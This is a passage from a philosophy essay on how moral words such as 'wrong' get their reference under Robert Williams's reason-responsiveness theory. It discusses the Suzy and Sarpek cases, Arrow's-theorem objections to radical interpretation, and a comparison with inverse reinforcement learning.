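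Robert Williams replies that his premises describe what a reason-responsive person would feel, but leave open which facts are her reasons. He imagines Sandra, who judges that Harry's cheating was deceitful and blames him without thinking about wrongness. Premise 2 allows this if being deceitful, in the relevant sense, entails being wrong. If some deceit is innocent, as when people plan a surprise party, further information must be able to undo Sandra's step from deceit to blame.

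He then gives a case in which Sally knows that Harry told tales about someone, either out of spite or in order to deceive, but can't tell which. For someone like Dancy, who thinks that reasons are always specific, "either spiteful or deceitful" is not itself a reason. Yet Sally should clearly blame Harry, because she knows that there is a reason to blame him even though she can't identify it. The same applies if she knows only that he did something wrong. This seems a good reply. A judgement of wrongness can show that blame is appropriate without itself being a reason for blame, just as a bank statement can show that you have money without being money.

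### The ten acts again

Suppose that the citizen of Utilitas who gave verdicts on ten acts reached her moral theory as responsibly as Sally did. We still assume that the wrong acts are those with property K. For each candidate, the table shows how many of her verdicts are true if "wrong" refers to it, and whether premises 2 and 4 rule it out.

| Referent | True verdicts | Is every act with the property wrong? | Is every act without it permissible? |
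|---|---|---|---|
| K | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| U | 10 | No: keeping the promise | No: killing one to save many |
| not-K | 3 | No: rescuing the child | No: robbing a neighbour |
| L | 10 | No: keeping the promise | No: the comforting lie |

K is the best candidate, although it makes three of her verdicts false. When we assumed that each verdict had a 90% chance of being correct, those three errors gave odds of 729 to 1 against K. Here they are not evidence against K, because she had good reasons for the beliefs that produced them.

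In the clearest example, someone kept a promise when breaking it would have given more pleasure, and she blames him for it. By the Kantian standard he did nothing wrong, so he does not deserve her blame on either interpretation. If "wrong" refers to K, her belief that he did wrong is false but reasonable, and blame is a reasonable response to it. If "wrong" refers to U, her belief is true but is not a good basis for blame. The two interpretations therefore place her error in either her belief or her blame, just as rival decompositions of a policy attribute the same choice to either odd desires or bad planning.

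The standard also excludes the degenerate interpretations. L does no better than U, since her condemning an act does not make it wrong. Under not-K, she would blame people for acting permissibly. If "wrong" is only a noise, like "bless you", she makes no judgement before she blames the robber, and the word does nothing to make her blame reasonable. These results assume that the interpreter has already identified her feeling as blame.

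For the Kantopian, K makes all ten verdicts true and makes sense of his blame. So both speakers refer to K, and they really disagree when they argue about killing one innocent person to save many.

### How this compares with assuming a planner

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a particular planner, such as the noisy chooser, and infers wants from behaviour. Williams's premises have a similar function because they connect what a person judges with what she feels, so an interpreter can infer from her blame which property she has in mind.

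The noisy chooser's formula does not depend on content, so it still applies if we swap cake and salad throughout. Williams's premises, by contrast, become false if we swap wrongness and failing to maximise pleasure, given that wrongness is K. Inverse reinforcement learning can also use assumptions that depend on content, since a normative assumption may be about rewards as well as planners. One example is the assumption that few people want to be poor, which resembles Williams's remark about the saucer of mud.

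Sensitivity to content makes a large difference when errors are systematic. A method that assumes a noisy chooser, whose errors are random, will misread someone who keeps making the same mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues demonstrating this. For example, if the woman buys a lottery ticket every Friday because she always overestimates her odds, the method may infer that she likes lottery tickets for their own sake. Assuming 90% reliability has the same weakness in Utilitas, where more verdicts from the same mistaken theory push the interpreter further towards U. Under Williams's standard, the interpreter would still select K after a hundred such verdicts, provided the woman held the theory for good reasons.

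Some researchers handle systematic error by modelling specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to the immediate future, and inferring them together with the person's preferences. This is closer to Williams's treatment of Sally, whose mistakes all come from one reasonable but false theory.

The two kinds of assumption also differ in what would make them false. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that a person has a reward function and a planner before anyone tries to infer them, so an assumption about her planner is a hypothesis about her that may be false. For Williams, an interpretation is correct because it is the most reason-responsive one, so there is no further fact about her beliefs and desires for it to match. An interpreter can still be wrong, but only by misjudging her circumstances and dispositions or by having a false theory of what is reasonable.

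Felappi, in *The Metaphysics of Representation by J. Robert G. Williams*, expects some readers to object that this reverses the order of explanation. They would say that the best interpretation attributes to them the belief that grass is green because they believe it, not the other way round. Williams does not try to explain such intuitions away, she notes, because he mainly aims to show that there is at least one consistent way to build representation out of a world without any. She adds that philosophers who like the biological part of his theory for its naturalism may dislike the appeal to rationality in the rest.

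Finally, Williams's premises make ethical assumptions. Vayrynen argues that certain views about how normative terms get their reference carry commitments about what is right or good. A familiar example is the view that "right" means "maximises happiness", which directly implies utilitarianism. Williams's premises assume less, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept them, but they still include a claim about when blame is reasonable. Someone who thinks we may reasonably blame a man for an act that is mean but permissible will reject premise 2, and will then need another argument to show that "wrong" does not refer to being either wrong or mean.

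## Checking whether the standard yields one answer

Williams tests his theory on two people for whom it might not give "wrong" a single referent. Suzy judges acts in a way that conflicts with how she blames people for them, and Sarpek lives by a depraved moral code. Other philosophers argue more generally that standards of rationality cannot settle what anyone believes or means.

### Suzy and the trade-off between belief and blame

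Suzy has a concept W that leads her to blame people in the usual way. She also infers that an act is W whenever she judges that it fails to maximise pleasure. She has no argument for this inference, and nothing she could learn would make her give it up. Sally, the convinced utilitarian of the previous section, makes the same inference, but only because of a moral theory she reached by careful thought. The two could give the same verdicts on all ten acts and blame the same people, but a convincing argument for Kant's ethics would change Sally's mind and not Suzy's.

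We still assume that wrong acts are those with property K, that of violating the categorical imperative. If Suzy's W refers to K, her blame makes sense but she forms her judgements badly, since the loss of some pleasure does not show that an act violates the categorical imperative. If W refers to U, the property of failing to maximise pleasure, she forms her judgements impeccably but blames people directly for failing to maximise pleasure, which is not a good basis for blame. Williams sees no principled reason to count either fault as worse, so he concludes that W does not determinately refer to wrongness.

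We can illustrate the difference between the two women with a simple score, though Williams gives no numbers. We rate from 0 to 1 how reasonably a speaker forms her judgements and how reasonably she moves from judgement to blame. The first rating has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w.

| Speaker and referent | Forming judgements | Moving to blame | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally, K | 1 | 1 | 1 |
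| Sally, U | 1 | 0 | w |
| Suzy, K | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| Suzy, U | 1 | 0 | w |

Sally's word refers to K whenever the weight w is below 1. That would make her moral theory false, but this doesn't affect the score, which measures reasonableness rather than truth. Suzy's word refers to K only if w is less than ½, and Williams's theory doesn't determine whether it is.

Williams responds by restricting the stability thesis to concepts that satisfy conceptual-role determinism. This is his premise that the best overall interpretation of a speaker makes the best sense of her link between W and blame. The premise holds for Sally but fails for Suzy. Williams thinks the restriction improves the thesis, because Suzy's concept plausibly has no determinate referent anyway. He compares her concept to "tonk", an invented logical word whose rules let a person infer anything from anything. He also mentions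 adding more to role R so that Suzy's concept would not play it, but sees no reason to prefer this.

Few people are as rigid as Suzy, but Williams needs ordinary speakers to be more like Sally, and some of them may reach their moral errors less responsibly than she did. Suppose a citizen of Utilitas adopted her parents' moral theory with little thought, so that her judgements rate only 0.7 if her word refers to K. Then K scores 1 − 0.3w and U scores w, so K scores higher as long as w is below about 0.77. K is therefore still the better interpretation of a fairly careless speaker, unless forming judgements well counts more than three times as much as blaming well.

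The restriction limits Williams's objection to Dunaway and McPherson, which works only if the egoists could be argued out of egoism. He objected that their theory makes the egoists' word "wrong" refer to imprudence. But if the egoists infer "wrong" from "imprudent" as rigidly as Suzy infers it from lost pleasure, his own theory does not determinately make the word refer to wrongness either.

A referee for the journal suggested two objections to Williams here. The first is that whether a person's disposition is basic or derived from a theory doesn't affect how reasonable she is. The second is that this difference doesn't affect our intuitions about disagreement. The second objection seems serious. If Suzy says that killing one innocent person to save many is not wrong, and a Kantopian says that it is, they sound as if they disagree, whether or not anyone could change Suzy's mind.

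### Sarpek's honour code

In Williams's example, Sarpek is a Klingon, one of the warrior people in *Star Trek*, who cares about personal honour and eliminating impurity. His opinions about which acts are immoral agree with ours only by accident. He judges that Theresa's kindness is W and blames her for it. An interpreter might take W to refer to wrongness or, say, dishonour.

The argument for wrongness requires that any reason-responsive person who judged Theresa's kindness wrong and unexcused would blame her for it. Williams sets out three views of Sarpek, labelled A, B and C here, and does not choose between them. The table shows what each implies if W refers to wrongness.

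| View | Is his judgement reasonable? | Is his blame reasonable? | What W refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Perhaps nothing determinate |
| B | Yes | Yes | Wrongness |
| C | Yes | No | Wrongness |

On view B, Sarpek's upbringing and experience have misled him so badly that his moral opinions are the only ones he could justifiably hold. Theresa does not deserve blame, but Sarpek would be ignoring the reasons he has if he did not blame her. This puts him in the same position as Sally.

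View C accepts that Sarpek's judgement is reasonable but denies that he is justified in blaming Theresa for being kind. This casts doubt on the premise about blame. If it is reasonable for him to believe that she did wrong, and reasonable for him not to blame her, it seems odd that he is disposed to blame people he believes have done wrong. Williams keeps the premise and accepts that Sarpek cannot be perfectly reasonable, since he must either believe, blame or run his mind in a way he should not. Reinterpreting W as dishonour would not help, because he would still blame Theresa for her kindness, and he would also be basing that blame on a judgement that does not support it.

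On view A, Sarpek's moral judgements are unreasonable too. Elizabeth Harman argues that we have a moral obligation to believe the relevant moral truths, so it can be wrong to hold a false moral judgement even when the evidence supports it. If W refers to dishonour, Sarpek's judgement about Theresa is true and he has good grounds for it, but no good reason to blame people for dishonour. The interpreter then has to trade off making his belief reasonable against making his blame reasonable, as with Suzy. Williams grants that this would make the exceptions to stability more significant.

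The number of exceptions depends on how far Harman's obligation extends. Williams finds Harman's argument most plausible for depraved beliefs and less plausible for errors like Sally's. If the obligation covered every false moral belief, Sally's judgements would also be unreasonable on the K reading, and her word might have no determinate referent. So the claim that Utilitas and Kantopia share a subject depends on people being able to make reasonable mistakes about morality.

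### Arrow's theorem and the ranking of interpretations

Suzy is hard to interpret because two criteria favour different interpretations of her. Anandi Hattiangadi argues that conflicts of this kind make radical interpretation impossible. Hattiangadi (2014), in *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, imagines an ideally rational interpreter called Mary, who knows every fact about Karl except what he thinks and means. Each constraint on interpretation, such as charity, ranks all the logically possible interpretations of Karl, with ties allowed. The argument has four steps:

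1. Each constraint on its own selects the wrong interpretation. Karl is not perfectly rational, for example, so some incorrect interpretation is more charitable than the correct one.
2. Mary must therefore combine the rankings to find the interpretation that is best overall.
3. By Arrow's theorem, no way of combining them satisfies a small number of plausible conditions.
4. The usual ways of avoiding Arrow's result make no sense when applied to interpretation.

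In the published version, *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, Hattiangadi (2020) claims that either Arrow's theorem or a variant of it applies, and concludes that Lewis's argument fails to show that the other facts fix the facts about meaning.

Williams would reject the first step, since on his theory the most reason-responsive interpretation is the correct one. But he still needs the second step, because reason-responsiveness covers both belief and blame.

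Kenneth Arrow was an economist who studied how a group could turn its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking. Majority voting can fail at this, and the same can happen with criteria for interpreting a speaker. Let E be the property of failing to serve one's own interests, and suppose that three criteria rank three candidates for what her word "wrong" refers to:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
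|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of her verdicts | U | K | E |
| Sense made of her blame | K | E | U |
| Naturalness | E | U | K |

U ranks above K on two of the three criteria, K ranks above E on two, and E ranks above U on two. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle with no best candidate.

Arrow's theorem extends this difficulty to every method that uses only the rankings. Applied to interpretation, his conditions are:

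- Range: the method works for any set of rankings that the criteria might produce.
- Ordering: the result ranks all the interpretations, without circles.
- Unanimity: if every criterion favours one interpretation over another, so does the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion prevails in every case, whatever the others favour.
- Independence: the overall comparison of two interpretations depends only on how each criterion ranks those two.

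According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, no method meets all of Arrow's conditions except in the simplest cases, so an interpreter must drop at least one. Unanimity is hard to give up, and restricting the range may not be enough, since Hattiangadi allows that a variant of the theorem might apply instead.

Non-dictatorship looks easier to drop, because it protects voters from unfair treatment and a criterion cannot be treated unfairly. An interpreter could let the link with blame settle every conflict and use the other criteria only to break ties. Suzy's word would then refer to K, and her case would not be a counterexample to the unrestricted stability thesis. But Williams could find no principled basis for this priority, and adopting it only to secure K would mean choosing a premise to get the desired referent.

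An interpreter who drops independence can score candidates by their position on each criterion. If the best candidate on each criterion gets two points, the middle one gets one and the last gets none, then U, K and E tie with three points each. Now add L, the list of acts the speaker condemns, and suppose it comes second for the truth of her verdicts and last on the other two criteria. With points running from three down to zero, U gets 6, K and E get 5 each, and L gets 2. Adding an absurd candidate has made U the winner, though every criterion still ranks U, K and E in the same order. It is hard to believe that what a word refers to could depend on whether such a candidate is included.

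There are other ways to violate independence, however. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, recommend violating it in a related problem about comparing the well-being of different people. An interpreter can also consider how much better one candidate is than another, not just how they rank. The weighted score for Suzy and Sally did this, and it is not a method of the kind Arrow considered. In an undated seminar abstract, Hattiangadi suggests that factors such as charity and naturalness are incomparable and so cannot be traded off, though she calls the suggestion highly tentative. Belief and blame are less obviously incomparable, because Williams assesses both by how well a person responds to reasons.

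An interpreter could also drop the requirement to rank every pair of interpretations. He could rank one interpretation above another when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise leave the two unranked. This rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions. It ranks K above U for Sally and gives no ranking for Suzy, which agrees with what Williams says about both.

But this rule also fails to choose a reading for the citizen who took over her theory from her parents. U makes her judgements slightly more reasonable and K makes her blame much more reasonable, so neither is better on one criterion and worse on none. The interpreter can prefer K to U only if K makes the speaker's moral thinking at least as reasonable as U does. To get a determinate referent for most people, he has to bring back weights, but he need not know them exactly. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is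 acceptable, K scores higher at all of them for any speaker whose judgements rate above one third on the K reading. Arrow's theorem is therefore a serious problem here if belief and blame are not even roughly comparable, but only a minor one otherwise.

### Two Karls and the next emerald

Buchanan and Dogramaci raise a different problem in *Representation and Rationality*. They discuss the view, which they attribute to Lewis, Williams and Adam Pautz, that an assignment of beliefs and desires to Karl is correct because it makes him most rational, given his sensory evidence and his dispositions to act. They argue that this view fails whether or not evidence permits more than one rational response.

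Suppose first that it does. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and he may rationally believe that the next one will be green or remain undecided. Buchanan and Dogramaci argue as follows:

1. Whatever Karl may rationally do here is possible for him. So one possible Karl believes that the next emerald will be green, and another, with the same evidence, is undecided.
2. These two Karls could have all the same dispositions to act. Both love green emeralds and blue ones, and both go looking. The believer expects a green emerald, while the undecided Karl is partly hoping for a blue one.
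3. So Karl's evidence and dispositions do not settle what he believes.

They also argue, more generally, that Karl's actions can rule out combinations of beliefs and desires but hardly any belief or desire on its own, because an interpreter can adjust one to suit the other, as in the bubble puzzle. The interpreter cannot ask what Karl would do if Karl believed that green emeralds were valuable, because facts about beliefs are what the theory is supposed to explain.

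Williams's theory also takes account of Karl's inner states, which gives him a reply that Buchanan and Dogramaci do not discuss. According to Pautz's summary in *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021), Williams holds that a person has a core belief when he is in an inner state that plays the role of belief, and the most rationalising interpretation gives that state its content. The believing Karl, unlike the undecided one, would have such a state about the next emerald.

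Williams dropped his requirement that a mind have a separate inner state for each belief after Pautz objected that a mind need not have one. He still holds that a thinker's internal structure determines which interpretations are available, so a creature that produced Sally's behaviour by consulting an enormous lookup table would not share her beliefs. Buchanan and Dogramaci could stipulate that the two Karls are also alike internally, but then it is much less obvious that the Karls could believe different things.

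Now suppose that evidence never permits more than one rational response. The argument then runs:

1. Exactly one set of beliefs is rational for Karl, given his evidence.
2. The interpreter can assign him those beliefs, together with whatever desires make his actions rational in the light of them.
3. On the resulting interpretation Karl is perfectly rational, so the theory counts it as correct.
4. But Karl is a human being, and human beings are not perfectly rational.

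A defender of the theory could reply that some desires are irrational whatever a person believes or does. Then the interpreter could not always find rational desires to explain Karl's actions. Lewis and Williams both mention a possible example, wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, though Buchanan and Dogramaci report that Williams's book leaves open whether that desire is irrational. Buchanan and Dogramaci think there are few such desires or none, so Karl would still count as almost perfectly rational.

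The second step also assumes that the interpreter can assign beliefs one at a time. If Karl thinks in something like a language, as Williams supposes human beings do, the interpreter assigns contents to the parts of his thoughts. A concept that occurs in many thoughts must have the same content in all of them, so an assignment that makes one of Karl's thoughts reasonable may make another unreasonable. This happens with Suzy, because no referent for W makes both her judgements and her blame reasonable.

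Buchanan and Dogramaci set moral cases aside. They chose emeralds because morality has no bearing on wanting a green one, and they are willing to restrict the argument to creatures that never think about moral matters. We can construct a moral version with two Sallys whose shared evidence permits them either to accept utilitarianism or to stay undecided. They blame the same people, and as in the emerald case, an interpreter cannot tell which of them accepts the theory. He may therefore be unable to work out what each believes about wrongness, but W still has the same link with blame for both, so it refers to K for both.

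Permissive reasons for blame would affect what W refers to. Suppose we may, but need not, blame people for acts that are mean but permissible. Then interpreting W as "wrong or mean" could make as good sense of Sally's blame as interpreting it as "wrong". But U would still not be an acceptable interpretation unless it were also reasonable to blame someone directly for keeping a promise when breaking it would have given more pleasure.

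### Vagueness, twisted interpretations and rival moralities

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson hold that any underdetermination left after an interpreter has applied every constraint is fatal. They say that a physical explanation of what Karla believes must rule out a world physically identical to ours where her beliefs are different or indeterminate. Hattiangadi's *Substantive Radical Interpretation and the Problem of Underdetermination* (2021) is about underdetermination in theories like Williams's.

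A defender of Williams can reply that when two interpretations tie, the facts about the speaker make her word indeterminate. It would be equally indeterminate in every world that matches ours physically, so the physical facts could still fix the facts about meaning, but there would be no single answer to what her word refers to. By contrast, Hattiangadi's Stockholm University profile, *Anandi Hattiangadi*, describes a forthcoming book which argues that the physical facts do not fix the facts about meaning, and that only contingent laws connect the two. On her view, Suzy's word might have exactly one referent even though no constraint on interpretation selects it.

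Some indeterminacy is harmless to someone who wants to know whether the speaker's moral claims are true. We can measure the harm by counting how many of the ten verdicts change from true to false when we move from one tied interpretation to another. Suppose it is vague whether arriving a minute late breaks a promise. Several properties might then be equally good candidates for what "wrong" refers to, but they would differ only over cases like this, and none of the ten verdicts would change. Every moral theory has borderline cases, and an interpreter can leave them unsettled without confusing one morality with another.

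A "twisted" interpretation gives the word a much stranger referent but also changes none of the verdicts. In Williams's version, each of Sally's concepts refers to something bizarre, but the distortions cancel out, as they did when Gamester and Williams swapped Boris Johnson with a toothbrush. For example, her concept of Harry's cheating might refer to a pebble, and W to a property that the pebble has in exactly the circumstances where the cheating was wrong.

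The premises about blame may not exclude this interpretation, because they concern whole judgements, which are still true in the same circumstances. Williams excludes it with his standard for good explanations. The twisted properties cannot explain anything, so a person who used them to explain what she saw would be reasoning badly.

Chalmers thinks the content of perception could solve such problems without an appeal to good reasoning. Part of a perceptual state might represent the relation "above" because its function is to respond when one thing is above another. Williams doubts that this is enough. We can define a twisted relation that holds between the stand-ins for two objects exactly when one of the objects is above the other. On an ordinary understanding of causes and functions, the same part of the state then also has the function of responding to the twisted relation. But even if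 Chalmers and Williams were both wrong and nothing excluded the twisted interpretation, a citizen of Utilitas would still be right and wrong about the same acts. If we applied the same twist to a Kantopian, the two would still disagree about killing one innocent person to save many.

A tie between K and U is much more serious, because they differ on three of the ten verdicts. If Suzy says that the comforting lie is not wrong, she is correct on one interpretation and mistaken on the other, and no fact about her makes either interpretation the right one. The lie is a clear case for both theories, and they disagree about it, so the problem is not vagueness at the edge of a moral theory. Sarpek's word would be indeterminate in the same way on view A.

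In his reply to Chalmers, Williams accepts that much of human thought is too messy to fit his examples exactly. He expects his theory to make only approximate predictions about reference, which may have exceptions or hold only under certain conditions. So an interpreter who meets a stranger in Utilitas whose verdicts match Sally's cannot yet conclude that the stranger's word "right" refers to K. The interpreter also has to find out how the stranger came by her moral theory and whether anything could persuade her to give it up.

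## Whether the choice of standard can be justified

Suppose the interpreter learns that the stranger reached her moral theory as responsibly as Sally did, and that a good argument could change her mind. By Williams's standard, the stranger's word "wrong" then refers to K, the property of violating the categorical imperative, if that is what wrongness is. Because the referent depends so heavily on the standard, the interpreter needs a reason to use this standard rather than another. That reason must be independent of the referent the standard gives, and the standard must not assume that referent from the start.

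### Three places the standard could come from

Williams takes his standard from the true theory of reasons. That standard depends on which beliefs and feelings a person has good reason to have, whether or not anyone knows it.

The standard could also come from how people typically think and act. Elliott reads Lewis this way, rejecting a common view that Lewis wanted interpretations to make people as rational as possible, which he finds in Williams among others. On Elliott's reading, our concepts of belief and desire get their content from folk psychology, the largely tacit theory that people use to understand one another. Folk psychology leads us to expect that people will mostly make sense, but also that they will cut corners and make mistakes. The best interpretation is the one that best fits these expectations, so an interpretation can fail by making someone too rational. Buchanan and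 Dogramaci's complaint that Karl would come out perfectly rational therefore does not apply to this standard.

In a letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis insisted that the folk distinction between rational and irrational is descriptive. If a descriptive standard determined what "wrong" refers to, a fact about human psychology would replace the normative premise, and the gap would not return.

Lewis's standard does not seem to settle the matter, though he only sketched it and we have to apply it ourselves. The principles that matter most to him require a state's content to fit its typical causes and effects. In Utilitas, news of lost pleasure typically leads people to judge an act wrong, and this judgement typically leads to blame. U, the property of failing to maximise pleasure, fits this pattern. So does K, if the citizens believe that losing pleasure violates the categorical imperative. Lewis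 then breaks ties with presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want. These count against a basic craving for a saucer of mud, but hardly against blaming people for lost pleasure or holding a mistaken moral theory. Our citizen condemned five of the ten acts, and four of those five are wrong by the Kantian standard, so she makes a fair amount of sense on either reading.

Elliott also stresses that Lewis's theory assigns content to a state by its role in a whole population. A man may believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays that belief's role in other people, even if his own behaviour suggests otherwise. On this view, if most people around Suzy are like Sally, Suzy's judgements have the same content as theirs, even though she rigidly infers "wrong" from lost pleasure.

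For everyone else, the answer may depend on which population we choose. If we look only at Utilitas, the judgement has a constant cause, lost pleasure, and a constant effect, blame. If we include Kantopia, only the link with blame is constant. That might support giving "wrong" the same referent in both places, but it would not settle whether that referent is K or U. Lewis accepted that folk psychology is not very definite about many unusual cases.

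Finally, the standard could come from judgements that interpreters share. Armstrong and Mindermann think people rely on such judgements when they read one another's preferences, even though the judgements vary with culture and with the order of the questions. Lewis's original principle of charity came close to this standard. As Elliott reports it, Lewis suggested that Karl and his interpreters should share a way of learning from evidence and a set of basic values, so that any difference in their opinions comes from their different experiences. But a Kantian who applied this in Utilitas would probably take "wrong" to refer to K, and a utilitarian would take it to refer to U. Using only what both communities accept wouldn't help, because it leaves out the three acts on which K and U differ.

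| Source of the standard | What "wrong" refers to in Utilitas, if wrongness is K |
|---|---|
| The true theory of reasons | K |
| How people typically think and act | Probably unsettled between K and U |
| Judgements that interpreters share | K for a Kantian interpreter, U for a utilitarian one |

### What supports the true theory of reasons

Williams's standard has some support independent of moral words, since it also excludes the bubble and grue interpretations. In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, Schroeter and Schroeter (2021) insist that principles of interpretation should give plausible results for words of every kind and not be tailored to normative ones. Williams's standard is at least a serious attempt to meet this requirement.

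Dogramaci suggests another justification, which is that we attribute beliefs and desires partly to predict and explain what people do, and a standard that ties beliefs to evidence and action could help us do this. But this seems to favour Elliott's Lewis over Williams. If the citizen predictably cuts corners, an interpreter who expects her to do so will predict her behaviour better than one who expects her to respond well to every reason. Williams can reply that his theory only ranks interpretations, and that the best one available may still make her fairly unreasonable. That is true, but our need to predict people does not explain why the ranking should use the reasons they really have instead of those they usually respond to.

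A better argument starts from a point of Miriam Schoenfield's, which Väyrynen discusses in *Normative Commitments in Metanormative Theory* (2018). If slight changes in how a community used "morally permissible" changed what the words referred to, then studying usage would be a good way to find out what is permissible. Most of us resist this idea. If usage fixed the referent in Utilitas, a survey there could establish that killing one innocent person to save many is not wrong. On Williams's theory, the survey could establish only that people in Utilitas think so. Anyone who finds the first result absurd has a reason to prefer Williams's standard, whatever she believes wrongness to be. This reason will not persuade someone who already rejects the stability thesis, since she can say that the survey's result is correct in the Utilitas sense of "wrong".

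### Which circle is vicious

Williams explains what "wrong" refers to partly by claiming that it makes sense to blame people for doing wrong. This explanation can harmlessly use the word it is about. An account of how "water" came to refer to H₂O can also mention water, because water existed before anyone had a word for it. Similarly, if cheating merited blame before anyone could call it wrong, that fact can help explain what "wrong" refers to.

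If the interpreter's beliefs about wrongness fixed what "wrong" refers to, something would have to fix the contents of those beliefs. If a second interpreter's beliefs did so, we would need a third interpreter, and so on. If the interpreter and the citizen fixed the contents of each other's beliefs, each one's beliefs would need content before they could fix the other's, so the explanation of reference would be viciously circular. The interpreter can still treat his beliefs as evidence about what people have reason to feel, as a chemist relies on her beliefs about water, but then he may be mistaken. So people may rely on shared human judgements to interpret one another, but those judgements cannot be the ultimate source of meaning.

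Elliott argues that a standard based on typical thinking doesn't have the same defect, even though it appeals to how people think, because Lewis defines all the mental states together. We write down all of folk psychology, replace its mental terms with variables, and identify the mental states with whatever physical states come closest to playing all the roles at once. No mental state has to be defined first, because the whole set is tied to sensory stimulation as input and behaviour as output.

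Elliott illustrates the advantage with Williams's example of an "option-fatalist", who is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. Whatever she does is trivially the best of her options, much as the woman who wants only "to do what she did" never fails. A rule that actions should be rational cannot rule out interpreting someone this way, but standards for reasonable belief can, provided that we work out her beliefs and options together. Similarly, an interpreter could identify "blame" and "wrong" together, without first recognising blame, though he would still need to rule out the interpretation that turns them into "approval" and "permissible".

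Facts about reasons can also create a vicious circle if they depend on what people think about reasons. Dogramaci describes a relativism, defended by Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street, on which a person's reasons depend on her own moral framework or evaluative attitudes. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people. If Street is correct, we need to know what the citizen thinks about right and wrong before we can say what she has reason to feel, but we were hoping to use what she has reason to feel to work out what she thinks about right and wrong.

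An interpreter who looks for a referent and a set of reasons that support each other, as Lewis's method might suggest, could probably accept either candidate. If her word refers to U, her moral framework is built around pleasure and gives her reason to blame people for losing it, and if it refers to K, her framework gives her reason to blame people for violating the categorical imperative. Williams's explanation therefore works best for someone who thinks that facts about reasons do not depend on anyone's opinion of them.

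### If moral reasons do not bind everyone

If Railton and Boyd are right that moral reasons depend on a person's aims, Williams falls back on premises restricted to people with a certain aim, T. This version need not be circular, because it relies on the conditional fact that anyone with T has reason to blame wrongdoers, which could be true before anyone's word referred to wrongness. But the interpreter must be able to tell who has T without already knowing what their word "wrong" refers to. He might manage this if T were something like living peacefully with others, but not if T were avoiding wrongdoing.

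The drawback is that the argument covers fewer people. If the citizens of Utilitas had the aim and the Kantopians lacked it, the two communities might be talking about different properties, even if their words had the same link with blame. This drawback is small if nearly all human beings share the aim, as Railton and Boyd's view suggests, though the argument might still not cover intelligent Martians.

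### Moral commitments in theories of reference

Even if Williams avoids a vicious circle, his premises make ethical claims, which may seem out of place in a theory of reference. Väyrynen argues that such claims are more common there than people realise. Suppose that two properties fit our use of "morally permissible" equally well, and that aborting a 24-week-old fetus has one of them but lacks the other. If the more natural property is automatically the referent, then naturalness decides whether "morally permissible" applies to the abortion. Väyrynen's argument then runs:

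1. Naturalness makes a difference to what is permissible.
2. Anything that makes such a difference is normatively relevant.
3. The claim that something is normatively relevant is itself a normative claim.
4. So this theory of reference is committed to a normative claim.

He argues in the same way about theories on which "right" refers to whatever property causally regulates our use of it.

Väyrynen himself considers an objection to the first step. A claim about the word "tiger" is not a claim about tigers, so a claim about what "permissible" applies to need not be a claim about what is permissible. He replies that we move freely from "'x is right' is true" to "x is right" only because we presuppose that the word follows suitable standards. If he learned that English tied "right" to defective standards, he might grant that "x is right" was true and still refuse to treat x as the thing to do.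 He admits he has not fully defended this reply. The objection seems stronger to the extent that naturalness explains why a word applies to an act but not the act's moral status.

Williams's theory openly relies on normative assumptions, as Väyrynen notes, so it does not depend on how this dispute turns out. Such assumptions do not automatically discredit a theory. Boyd's causal theory requires the property that regulates our use of "good" to do so in a way that helps our knowledge of goodness grow. We cannot say which property does this without asking what is good, and Väyrynen thinks Boyd can accept that.

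The important thing is how much a theory assumes. A Kantian and a utilitarian can both accept Williams's premises, which do not assume that "wrong" refers to K. But an interpreter with no moral theory cannot derive K from them.

### Interpreters guided by reasons*

Kantians and utilitarians disagree about morality, but both use the concept of a reason. We can pose a more radical challenge by imagining people who use a different concept instead.

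In *Normative Concepts*, Eklund describes Martians who notice that humans take an interest in what is "right". Out of purely scientific interest, they introduce a word, "thgir", for whatever property "right" refers to, and they never use it to recommend anything. The two words refer to the same property, yet "thgir" does not seem to be normative. Eklund is inclined to think that a concept is normative because of its role in deliberation and motivation, regardless of what it refers to.

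Perhaps two words can play the same role in guiding action and still refer to different properties, if the reverse is possible. Schroeter and Schroeter set out the problem that Eklund drew from this possibility in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). A foreign community might have a word "right" that guides action exactly as ours does but refers to another property. Someone who believes that reality itself favours certain ways of acting will want to ask which community's word refers to the favoured property. But she seems unable even to state this question, because if she asks in English which acts are right, she is only asking what our word applies to. A foreigner who asks in his language has the same trouble.

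According to Eklund, her only viable way out is the thesis that two words with the same normative role must have the same referent, which he calls referential normativity. He does not say whether it is true. Williams's stability thesis makes a similar claim about "wrong", so Williams's theory seems to offer this way out. But his procedure depends on the word "reason", and we can extend Eklund's scenario to that word too.

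Suppose that some interpreters guide their beliefs and feelings by reasons*. These mostly coincide with reasons, but a person has reason* to blame someone directly for failing to maximise pleasure, and not for violating the categorical imperative. The interpreters call an interpretation correct* if it makes the speaker most responsive to reasons*. They apply this standard to Sally as follows:

1. Judging an act W leads her directly to blame whoever did it.
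2. Reasons* support direct blame in response to the judgement that an act has U, and not in response to the judgement that it has K.
3. So she is most responsive to reasons* if W stands for U.

They get the same referent for a Kantopian, because his direct link between W and blame is the same as hers.

| Standard | Referent in Utilitas | Referent in Kantopia | Who is mistaken about the three disputed acts |
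|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | K | K | The citizen of Utilitas |
| Reasons* | U | U | The Kantopian |

Either standard gives both communities the same referent and explains why they disagree. The starred interpreters don't have to be wrong about any fact about Sally. They can agree that K makes her most responsive to reasons, and add that they don't interpret people that way.

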